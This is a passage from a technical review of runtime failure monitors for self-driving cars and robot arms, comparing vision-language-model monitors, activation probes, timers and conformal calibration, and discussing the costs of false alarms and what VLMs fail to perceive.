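The monitor was much better at detecting needless reactions than missed hazards. In a variant where annotations marked the decision point in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as brake lights in a video advertisement. It caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real but unusual-looking hazard, such as a pressurised fire hose lying across the lane. To catch those cases, the VLM must itself recognise the hazard. If it mistakes the hose for debris, as the car did, it will predict that the car will continue.

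Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a video generator, made every clip, so these figures don't measure how well the monitor would work on real footage. The car's speed and heading are also estimates from the generated video. The clips cover only 15 families of scenarios, varied by weather, lighting and setting. One family, a road mural, accounted for half of the variant's 42 errors.

The researchers also tuned the prompt on the clips they used for testing. They tried more than 30 wordings of an instruction telling the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. The chosen wording raised the single-stage monitor's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%, a larger gain than adding the second stage did. Some of that gain could disappear on new scenarios.

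The fine-tuned monitor's score depended heavily on the test clips. It scored 93.6% when the training data included other versions of the test scenarios, but at most 73.6% when it was tested on whole groups of scenarios left out of training. The annotated variant had scored 82.1% without fine-tuning. SAVANT's fine-tuned model may have scored 93.8% partly for a similar reason, since its training and test images came from the same collection.

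The two-stage monitor can currently review recordings but is too slow for live monitoring. Its median response time on an H200, a data-centre graphics card, was 46.9 seconds for clips that mostly last five seconds.

### Two kinds of robot failure

A robot arm usually has more time than a car, and its task is easier to put into words. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor for robots that run a diffusion policy, a network that generates a short sequence of movements from what the robot observes. The paper divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan and may jerk about or hit something. In a task progression failure, it moves smoothly but doesn't complete the task, for example because it puts a cloth down in the wrong place.

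A statistical check called STAC looks for erratic failures. In the tests on a real robot, the policy planned 16 actions, carried out four and then planned again. The old and new plans therefore overlap for 12 actions, and if the robot is behaving consistently, the two should roughly agree there. STAC adds up the disagreement over the run:

score = Σ D(old plan, new plan)

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions. STAC compares distributions because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Two single plans drawn at random could differ completely without anything being wrong, but the distributions would still match.

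The method sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. The threshold is a value that 95% of those runs' final scores fall below, so only about 5% of successful runs of the same kind should set off the alarm.

A VLM looks for the failures that STAC can't detect. It receives about one frame per second from the start of the run, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, such as whether the left lid is closed, answers them, assesses progress, and then outputs "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does.

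### How much the VLM contributed

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The table gives the recall and false alarm rate of the VLM they chose for each task. The first three rows are for simulated robots. The figures for the chair come from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), which describes the same work.

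| Task and type of failure | STAC | VLM | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99% / 6% | GPT-4o: 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, no progress | 65% / 3% | GPT-4o: 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth, no progress | 12% / 7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table, real robot | 80% / 10% | GPT-4o: 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

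Sentinel's 100% detection rate, with 13% false alarms, comes from the first row, where the VLM contributed almost nothing. STAC alone caught 99% of failures with half as many false alarms. Combining two detectors in this way nearly adds their false alarm rates. If their errors were independent, rates of 6% and 9% would give 14.5%, close to the observed 13%.

The cloth task is better evidence for the VLM. The robot tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object, and it did so smoothly, so STAC missed 88% of the failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught most of them. Taking a majority vote over three different prompts halved its false alarm rate, which was 16% with a single prompt.

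Performance depended heavily on the choice of VLM, and no model did well on every task. GPT-4o did well on the box but flagged 95% of the successful runs with the cloth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well with the cloth, but on the box it caught only 55% of the erratic failures and flagged 65% of the successes. The table shows the better VLM for each task, chosen after the results were known, so an engineer who had to choose beforehand could have ended up with a useless monitor.

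### Why a single image led to "failure"

The researchers also tested the VLMs with only the current image. In the box task, all three then flagged at least 93% of the successful runs as failures. A closed lid lies flat against the box and no longer looks like a lid, so without an earlier image of it open, the VLMs couldn't tell that it was closed. The prompt also stated the elapsed time, and when the time limit arrived and a VLM couldn't find any closed lids, it classified the run as a failure. In one published answer for a successful run, the VLM wrote that the lids weren't visible, which suggested they hadn't been folded, and that the time was up.

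With video, GPT-4o's false alarm rate on the box fell from 100% to 9%. More detailed prompts for the single image had made almost no difference, so the problem was the missing earlier frames. A single image can be enough if the final state is obvious. From single images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged only 18% of the successes with the cloth, presumably because a cloth lying over an object looks the same whatever happened before.

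Video takes longer to process, and GPT-4o needed 14 seconds on average to respond. The researchers consider this acceptable because a robot that is only failing to make progress isn't an emergency. In the chair task, though, GPT-4o's average detection time was 12.9 seconds, which is shorter than its average response time. The published detection time is therefore probably the time of the last frame, without the wait for GPT-4o's answer.

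### A clock as a rival monitor

When the VLM is told how much time has passed, it is unclear how much of its success comes from the video. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan et al., 2026) examined this using data released by Sentinel's developers. In many robot experiments, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed time will then catch the failures without flagging the successes, even with no camera.

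They built such a clock and set its threshold by Sentinel's own rule, so it went off once a run had lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing. The clock scored 0.89 to 1.00 on the real chair task and ten settings of a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. On the chair task, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and the clock 0.90. With only ten successful and ten failed runs, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.10 to 0.20, so GPT-4o may have been no better than the clock.

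STAC has the same problem, because its score can only grow as a run gets longer. To remove the effect of run length, Li and colleagues compared runs that were all still going at the same moment. A quarter of the way through the block task, STAC's balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.63, not much better than guessing.

Elapsed time is a legitimate signal, because a robot that takes unusually long has often failed. But a timer needs almost no compute, so a VLM is only worth running if it detects more failures than the timer or detects them earlier. The released data offer little evidence that it does either.

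The audit didn't cover the box task, and a clock would probably have done worse there. The VLMs' false alarms came when successful runs reached the time limit, which suggests those runs continued after the task was done.

### Newer models

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) come close to repeating the VLM part of the test with newer models. They collected 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources and asked 13 VLMs whether each attempt had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.69.

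GPT-4o's 0.69 here is far below its 0.95 on the small chair test, so that test was probably easy. The VLMs in *FailBench* also judged finished attempts, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot was failing or merely slow. But none of the 13 was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

The VLMs did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but they were close to guessing when the outcome depended on whether two parts were touching. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", the opposite of the single-image error in the box task. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points.

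Fine-tuning had worked well for SAVANT, but its benefits didn't carry over to new sources here. The five VLMs that their developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest, and below the models they were fine-tuned from. Two of the five answered "failure" to almost everything.

In *MotorMind* (2026), one VLM both controls a robot and monitors it during the task. With GPT-6 Sol as the VLM, the robot completed its tasks 83.3% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the monitoring was, but an analysis of the failures found two main causes, and one was a monitoring error: the VLM claimed the task was complete too early. The other was misjudging what was where in the image. A VLM that checks its own work may well repeat the error that caused the failure.

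Monitoring a robot may not require an external VLM. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *Progress Probes P²* that a simple probe on a robot policy's own activations can match or beat VLM-based monitors and run at least five times faster.

### From recordings to real use

The failures these monitors are meant to catch do happen in deployed cars. Adejumo and colleagues based 42 of their 112 scenario types on documented incidents. Robotaxis have interfered with firefighters at active fire scenes, and an automated vehicle passed a school bus while children were boarding. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could let them drive onto a flooded road.

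There is much less evidence that a VLM would have prevented such incidents. Runwal and colleagues tested their observer on public datasets and say the next step is a trial on their university's test vehicle. Brusnicki and colleagues also leave tests in a vehicle to future work. Adejumo and colleagues haven't tested their monitor on real footage or let it intervene.

Robots are further along than cars, because a failed attempt at pushing a chair does little harm. Besides the 20 runs with the chair, *MotorMind*'s system successfully placed objects with a real arm in 95% of attempts. That system acts on its own monitoring, whereas Sentinel's results cover only the failures it detected, not those it prevented.

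Detecting a failure is only useful if the response makes things better. A car that stops on a motorway because of a false alarm creates a new hazard, and a robot that stops while holding a heavy object may drop it. Li and colleagues argue that measuring whether the response helps requires a separate controlled experiment, in which the system responds to the alarms and researchers record the outcomes, including problems caused by delays and wrong responses.

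## When is an alarm worth having?

A monitor helps if responding to its alarms prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. This depends not only on its recall and false alarm rate, but also on how often it gives a verdict, how often the system fails and what happens after an alarm.

### False alarms per hour

The two-stage driving monitor by Adejumo and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 12%. Suppose a faster version of it gave one verdict every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If the car drove faultlessly, the expected number of false alarms per hour would be

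360 × 0.12 ≈ 43

To get down to one an hour, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.3%.

The number could be lower than 43 in ordinary driving, because the researchers built their test clips around confusing sights, such as a stop sign on a billboard, and most ten-second stretches of a real drive contain nothing like that. It could also be higher, because the researchers tuned the prompt on these artificial clips, and real roads add glare, dirty lenses and sights that nobody thought to generate. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing on many hours of ordinary driving.

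Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 43 false alarms to about five if errors were independent, but would remove fewer if the same object repeatedly caused false alarms. Waiting for the second result also takes ten seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, measured this trade-off for a monitor of Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia driving model that describes its next manoeuvre in words and plans a path. The monitor uses a language model to judge whether the path matches the description. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two flags in a row instead of one raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60. With three, recall fell to 0.44. The F1 score barely changed between one flag (about 0.70) and two (0.71), so requiring a second flag mostly replaced false alarms with missed failures.

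Even a correct flag may not call for action. In 100 cases where the stated manoeuvre was sound, people found 26 paths that didn't match it, but only seven of those paths were unsafe. Stopping the car for the other 19 would have interrupted a safe plan.

### When the response does harm

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) is about language-model agents rather than robots, but its calculation applies to any monitor. A small model monitored each agent and predicted whether it would fail. After an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The predictions were good (AUC 0.94), yet the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 35–39% on a question-answering benchmark, depending on the type of intervention.

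To see why, compare the same tasks with and without the monitor. Let p be the agent's normal failure rate, r the share of failures that the intervention rescues and d the share of successes that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failures (r) and spoiled about 56% of the successes (d), so the formula predicts a 4.5-point gain in the success rate. The best gain in the full test of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, the intervention would lower the success rate by 22 points. It helps only when the failure rate is above d / (r + d), or about 82%.

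Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would have raised the success rate by at most four to eight percentage points, because the agents responded badly to corrections midway through a task. They recommend a trial of about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it.

### Replaying the same moment

Researchers can return a simulated robot to exactly the same moment and try a different response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. While the policies worked on tabletop tasks, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps, then restarted from these saved states 128,340 times.

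After each restart, the robot either carried on as before or followed a short recovery script, in which it paused, sometimes put down what it was holding, and backed away before trying again. The researchers used the records of the runs to calculate the loss from a third response, which was to stop and reset the scene.

The response to an alarm made a large difference to whether a run could still succeed. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on the main set of tasks, and 14 of these contained a moment from which carrying on had an estimated chance of success of at least 50%. The recovery script raised the number to 33. For π0.5, the number was 25 of 55 failures with either response. When the researchers deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script did harm, lowering the number from 51 to 41 of 87 failures in one setting.

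Stopping and resetting saves the rest of a doomed run but wastes a good one. The researchers measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. For 1,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, the published rates imply the following:

| | Number | Effect of each, in resets | Total, in resets |
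|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 121 | 0.09 saved | 11 saved |
| False alarms | 63 | 1.24 lost | 78 lost |

One false alarm cancels out the savings from about 14 caught failures. This monitor would break even at a false alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a rate no higher than about 3% to break even.

The monitor that predicted failures best also had the worst outcome. It was a small network trained on the policy's activations, in the style of an earlier method called SAFE. The next table shows how many checks of detection quality and timing each monitor passed across all settings, and how much it added to the cost of a completed task with OpenVLA-OFT, compared with never intervening:

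| Monitor | Checks passed | Added cost, in resets |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-style network | 15 of 15 | 0.499 |
| Hand has stopped moving | 13 of 20 | 0.084 |
| Jerky movement | 13 of 20 | 0.056 |
| Clock that stops every run at step 168 | 14 of 20 | 0.004 |

The SAFE-style network ranked runs well, but the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produced a rate of 26.5% on new data. The comparison with the simpler monitors is somewhat unfair, because the network was tested on tasks it hadn't trained on, while the simpler monitors were tested on new runs of familiar tasks. The clock added almost no overhead.

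Across all settings, the real monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of detection and timing, but none clearly lowered costs on the main tasks. Using the recovery script instead of a reset made the added cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but still produced no saving. Monitoring did lower costs in some tests of a weakened policy, most of all where the policy failed 34% of the time, which is consistent with the formula for agents.

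This calculation includes only lost time. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and nothing broke. Where a failure means a collision, preventing one would be worth much more, so a monitor could raise more false alarms and still be worth having. None of the monitors in the study was a VLM, but the same calculation applies to VLMs.

### Cheaper rivals to a VLM

A VLM also takes far more computation than a monitor that uses activations the robot's policy has already computed. The progress probe by Bhardwaj and colleagues is a linear formula that estimates from these activations how much of the task remains. To train it, they label each moment of a successful run with the share of time left, so they need neither failed runs nor human labels. The monitor's score is

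score = estimated share remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a successful run)

If successful runs take 100 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold.

They compared it with Robometer, a VLM with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video, and with a SAFE network. The test used 600 simulated runs by π0.5, half of them failures. The columns for failures caught and average alarm time use thresholds or settings that vary between methods, so they complement the AUC rather than replace it:

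| Monitor | AUC for whole runs | AUC for single moments | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Average alarm, share of run elapsed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 64% | 60% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.894 | 77% | 75% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer | 0.779 | 0.666 | 33% | 67% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | 72% | 56% | 550 ms |

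The fine-tuned VLM was slightly more accurate than the probe but took about 20,000 times as long per check. Like SAFE-MLP, it also needed failed runs to train on.

However, the probe's score depends partly on elapsed time. The expected share remaining falls with every step, so a robot whose activations never change appears further and further behind. As with Sentinel, elapsed time alone could therefore explain some of the AUC for whole runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that run length alone gave an AUC of 1.0 on their data.

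On a real robot arm, the probe and the fine-tuned Robometer performed similarly, with published average AUCs for single moments of 0.78 and 0.75. The unweighted averages of the six task scores are lower, at 0.72 and 0.70, so the published figures must weight the tasks differently or contain a mistake.

The probe did worst on the coffee-bean pouring task, with an AUC of 0.26, while Robometer without fine-tuning reached 0.66. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans fill only a small part of the image and may hardly affect the policy's activations. But a probe trained without the coffee-bean task scored 0.84 on it. With only 20 runs per task, these figures are unstable.

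*Hide-and-Seek* trains a small recurrent network on the policy's activations, using only the outcome of each run. Most moments in a failed run look normal, so labelling them all as failures would mislead the network. Training therefore follows two rules: the network's highest score in a failed run should exceed its highest score in a successful one, and scores within a failed run should be higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

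On simulated tasks with the OpenVLA policy, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports this comparison with a VLM:

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.843 | 0.001 s |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.712 | 2.343 s |

The test put the VLM at a disadvantage because a single flagged frame marked the whole run as a failure. Requiring several flags would probably have helped. The small network also had a calibrated threshold and 210 training runs with known outcomes, while the VLM had neither. Qwen3-VL-8B is much weaker than the best VLMs of late 2026, though those would hardly be faster.

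On average, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before the failure began, by 2–8% of the run's length. GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure, and human raters agreed with about 91% of its marks.

A failure score can also be useful without an alarm. At each decision, the researchers had the π0 policy generate several possible movements, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the policy's success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%, and there were no false alarms because the robot never stopped.

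A VLM still has advantages. It can monitor a system whose activations are inaccessible, such as another company's product. It can start from a written instruction, without example runs of the task, and it may detect an outcome that the policy's activations don't reflect, such as spilled beans. It can also give a reason for its verdict. The Qwen monitor had to do this every time, but the comparison scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the reasons were right.

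An engineer could run a probe all the time and use a VLM to check only its alarms. This could remove some false alarms with little extra computation, but it would not catch failures that the probe missed.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Several of these monitors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which limits the false alarm rate without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, for a limit of 10%, it works like this:

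1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the monitor, say 39.
2. Note the highest score that each run reached at any moment.
3. Sort these 39 scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the 36th as the threshold, because (39 + 1) × 0.9 = 36.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 4 in 40, or 10%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that using each run's highest score is conservative but makes this limit apply to the whole run, not just one moment.

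The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor with random scores would satisfy it while missing about 90% of failures. It also applies per run, so a robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could still raise 20 false alarms a day.

The same idea can limit how often a monitor wrongly declares a system safe. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applies it to requirements over time, such as having kept enough distance ahead for the last 0.4 seconds. A small image network, not a VLM, estimates the margin by which the requirement holds. The monitor then subtracts a correction, set by calibration, for the network's tendency to overestimate this margin. If the estimate is 2.0 metres and the correction is 1.5, at least 0.5 metres should remain, so the monitor certifies the moment as safe.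 If the result is negative, it reports "uncertain".

The monitor can combine requirements without retraining. For "A and B", it takes the smaller of the two corrected margins, and for "A or B", the larger. One calibration can cover every such combination.

The guarantee comes in two strengths. The weaker one holds for a randomly chosen moment with 90% probability, and the stronger one for all moments of an episode together. The researchers tested both on small bird's-eye images made from Waymo's driving records. The table shows one version of the monitor:

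| Requirement over the last 0.4 s | Moments that were safe | Certified, weaker guarantee | Certified, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough clearance ahead | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| A condition that usually held | 96% | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| A condition that often failed | 62% | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| Three strict conditions together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

A monitor with the stronger guarantee can end up certifying almost nothing, but the weaker guarantee allows dangerous errors more often than "90%" suggests. For the condition that usually held, the monitor with the weaker guarantee certified 32% of the unsafe moments as safe. It still met the guarantee, because only 4% of all moments were unsafe and the guarantee allows errors at up to 10% of all moments. With the stronger guarantee, the monitor certified none of the unsafe moments in this test as safe.

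Another approach lets an engineer choose when in an episode false alarms are most acceptable. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a learned safety condition still holds for a controller, and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that it doesn't. If the condition is valid, the chance of any alarm during the episode stays below a chosen limit. A setting can make early alarms harder to trigger, which avoids unnecessary interruptions but delays detecting real problems.

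### When conditions change

Conformal calibration assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera or a different warehouse can break this assumption, and so can gradual changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior, and concludes that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. The same limit applies to STAC, the statistical half of Sentinel, because Agia derives its guarantee only for runs from the calibration conditions.

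In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how much such changes affect a SAFE monitor on a real robot arm. They calibrated the monitor on ordinary runs and tested it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks. With the π0 policy, its F1 score, averaged over many thresholds, was 0.41. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the calibration data raised the score to 0.45, and adding them to the training data as well raised it to 0.54. But failures were so common in this test that answering "failure" every time would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the full method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always answering "failure".

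One possible remedy is to recalibrate regularly on recent runs, which requires only successes from normal operation. But if every alarm stops the robot, the runs that would have succeeded despite a high score never finish. The recent successes then all have low scores, so each recalibration lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. To avoid this, an engineer would have to let the robot continue after some alarms, where that is safe, and record how those runs end.

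## What do vision-language models fail to see?

Recalibrating a monitor's threshold can't help if the VLM gives a correct and an incorrect description the same score. Contrastive VLMs do this for whole categories of content, such as negation and left versus right. Generative VLMs do better on some of these but fail in other ways.

### Why contrastive models neglect more than word order

In a training batch of 1,000 image-caption pairs, CLIP has to find the caption for a photo of a dog on grass among 999 others, most of them about things like kitchens, cars and football matches. Detecting "dog" and "grass" is enough to find the right one. The word "not" would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "a dog that is not on the grass". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rarely happens. A model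 can therefore do well in training while treating a caption as an unordered "bag of words".

The captions also leave a lot out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. People rarely mention what is absent from a photo, and writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six. They searched LAION-2B, the training data of OpenCLIP, for words that express counts, spatial relations and negation, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 1.7% of the captions state a count that the image shows, 0.1% express a visible spatial relation and 0.1% express a visible negation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

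More data of the same kind has the same gaps. Kamath and colleagues found that these skills did not appear by default with larger models or larger datasets, but that explicitly asking annotators to include the missing information helped.

### Tests of contrastive models

Four recent papers tested CLIP on such content. For word order, Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, used captions with the words rearranged. For negation, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, used multiple-choice questions. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed one detail of a true caption, and Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, reversed left and right. The table shows how often CLIP gave the correct caption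 the highest score:

| Test | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One object changed | 95.5% | 50% |
| Colour changed | 82.7% | 50% |
| Count changed | 66.5% | 50% |
| Words rearranged | 54.1% | 20% |
| Left and right reversed | 49.6% | 50% |
| Correct caption contains a negation | 3% | 25% |

The result for negation is far worse than guessing. A simple explanation is that "not" hardly changes the embedding. For a photo with a dog and no cat, the correct caption is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong ones is "This image does not include a dog". The wrong caption would then fit better, because it mentions the dog in the picture. When the correct caption only stated what was present, CLIP chose it 82% of the time.

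Neither larger versions of CLIP nor SigLIP did better on these questions. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested two medical VLMs on chest X-rays. Adding negation to the answers lowered the accuracy of BioMedCLIP by 15.8% and CONCH by 33.2%. A method that uses a contrastive VLM to search for X-rays with "no chest drain" may therefore return X-rays that show a chest drain.

CLIP's embedding carries a little information about counts. *CountVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting in videos, cites earlier work in which CLIP's predicted counts clustered around a few common numbers, whatever the object. In the test with changed details, SigLIP scored near chance for counts, colours and even objects. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing* attributes this to SigLIP's training, which scores each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other. But SigLIP classifies images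 well, so its near-chance score for changed objects could also mean that something went wrong in the test.

Retraining can improve a model on one weakness and barely change another. Li, Huang and Tian trained CLIP to fill in masked words using the image, and masked parts of the image using the caption. This raised its score on word order from 54.1% to 76.0%. On a test of spatial relations, where guessing gives 41.7%, its score rose only from 41.8% to 43.2%.

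### Information that the comparison loses

CLIP's failure on left and right doesn't mean that its image encoder discards positions. The score depends on a single comparison between two vectors. For two captions with opposite directions, the difference in score is

image embedding · (embedding of caption 1 − embedding of caption 2)

The two caption embeddings differ, but CLIP scores the right caption higher only if the image embedding has a positive component along the direction from the wrong caption's embedding to the right one's. CLIP's training does little to encourage this.

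Li, Du and colleagues recover the direction from the same encoder without any training. They compare each noun in the caption with each patch of the image, find the centre of each noun's matching patches, and subtract one centre from the other. If the cup's centre is at 0.3 of the image's width and the plate's is at 0.7, the difference is −0.4, so the cup is to the left of the plate. A monitor that checks where something is could use this calculation instead of the usual similarity score.

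Sammani and colleagues found something similar for negation. A linear classifier using values from the fourth layer of CLIP's text encoder could tell negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy. They then shifted the encoder's values in the "negation" direction during image searches such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The share of searches with a correct top result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by a generative VLM. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) also places the problem in the link between images and text rather than in either encoder alone.

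### Cut-offs, look-alikes and bad light

The modality gap makes fixed cut-offs on similarity scores fragile. Csurka and colleagues set their cut-off by hand because the scores were low, which they attribute to the gap. A different VLM or sentence style could shift the scores enough that the same cut-off accepts almost everything or almost nothing.

Vision-language models also have difficulty distinguishing similar classes. Even the best CLIP-based detector of unfamiliar inputs missed more than half of those that resembled familiar classes. Training probably contributes, because a batch seldom contains two similar bird species, so CLIP can usually find the right caption without telling them apart.

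Poor light could be a bigger problem for a safety monitor. The version of CLIP that Hu and colleagues used, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, rarely misclassified an unaltered RIVAL10 image. When they changed the brightness, its "robust accuracy" was 14.8%, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten classes. They don't report how strongly they changed the brightness. Robust accuracy often counts an image as correct only if the answer stays correct under every change tested, so accuracy under a typical change may have been higher.

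If CLIP really is that inaccurate in bad light, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever CLIP disagrees with the target network would go off almost constantly in those conditions, including on at least 85% of the network's correct outputs. The alarms would indicate little more than bad light, which a simple brightness measurement can detect with far less computation. The crashes that NHTSA is investigating happened in conditions like glare, so an engineer who wants to use CLIP in a car should first test it on dark and overexposed images.

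### What generative models miss

Generative VLMs process the image and the question together, which helps with some of these tasks. Qwen3.6, for example, chose the right caption in 74.8% of the left-right comparisons, judged by the probability it assigned to each answer. But these models can still inherit weaknesses from their vision encoders. *CountVideoBench* (2026) notes that the encoder's trouble with counting carries over to the language model, and *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found counting especially difficult when an image contained several types of object.

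A model can also score highly while relying little on the image. In one test by Li, Du and colleagues, Qwen3.6 chose between a correct caption and one that swapped who does what to whom, as in "the grass is eating the horse". It chose the correct caption 94.0% of the time. When they replaced each image with an unrelated one, it still chose the same caption 88.4% of the time, because that caption was more plausible. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, because implausible scenes are the ones it most needs to recognise.

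### Searching for conditions that cause failure

Revelio, presented at ICML in 2026, searches for combinations of conditions under which a generative VLM consistently gives the wrong answer. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, define a failure mode as a set of concepts C, such as a distant barrier and fog, for which

P(wrong answer | image contains C) ≥ 0.6

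In one test, a driving simulator draws a road scene and the VLM must choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. In the other, an image generator draws a room and the VLM must say whether it contains a particular hazard, such as a risk of a child getting cut. In both tests, written rules determine the right answer from the concepts in the scene.

The 30 driving concepts allow about a billion combinations, and the budget covers only 200, with five images each. Revelio offers two ways to choose them:

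- **Beam search** starts with single concepts, keeps five promising candidates and adds one more concept to each, up to five concepts. It favours sets with a high failure rate but subtracts a penalty for overlap with sets it has already kept, so that it doesn't find the same failure five times.
- **Thompson sampling** starts from beam search results and fits a statistical model that predicts the failure rate of untried sets, along with its uncertainty. It then tries sets that could plausibly have a high rate and updates the model after each one.

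The researchers took the ten worst sets that Thompson sampling found for each VLM and tested them on 20 new images per set. The table compares their average failure rate with that of randomly chosen sets:

| VLM | Driving, random | Driving, worst ten | Indoors, random | Indoors, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 9.5% | 96.0% | 1.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 74.5% |
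| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.5% | 100% | 0.9% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.1% | 100% | 0.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 100% | 2.2% | 59.0% |

Even a VLM with a low average failure rate can fail almost every time in particular conditions. The driving results held up well on new images, but many of the indoor results didn't. Five images are a small sample. If a VLM's true failure rate on a set is 20%, it has about a 6% chance of failing on three or more of the five images, which is enough for the set to count as a failure mode.

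Chance can't explain everything, though. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, beam search reported failure modes in 8.4% of the indoor sets it tried, but the worst ten failed on only about 2% of new images. One possible reason is that the questions in the second test were easier, since a set of indoor concepts can match several safety rules and the rule determines the question.

Some VLMs missed real hazards. At a green light with a dumpster in the lane, Qwen3-VL described the dumpster as being on the pavement and recommended driving on. Gemini 3 Flash described a cyclist as "not close enough to require a stop", and the simulated car hit the cyclist. Others overstated the danger. Sonnet recommended an emergency stop because of a distant barrier in fog, and Haiku reported a shock risk from a covered socket.

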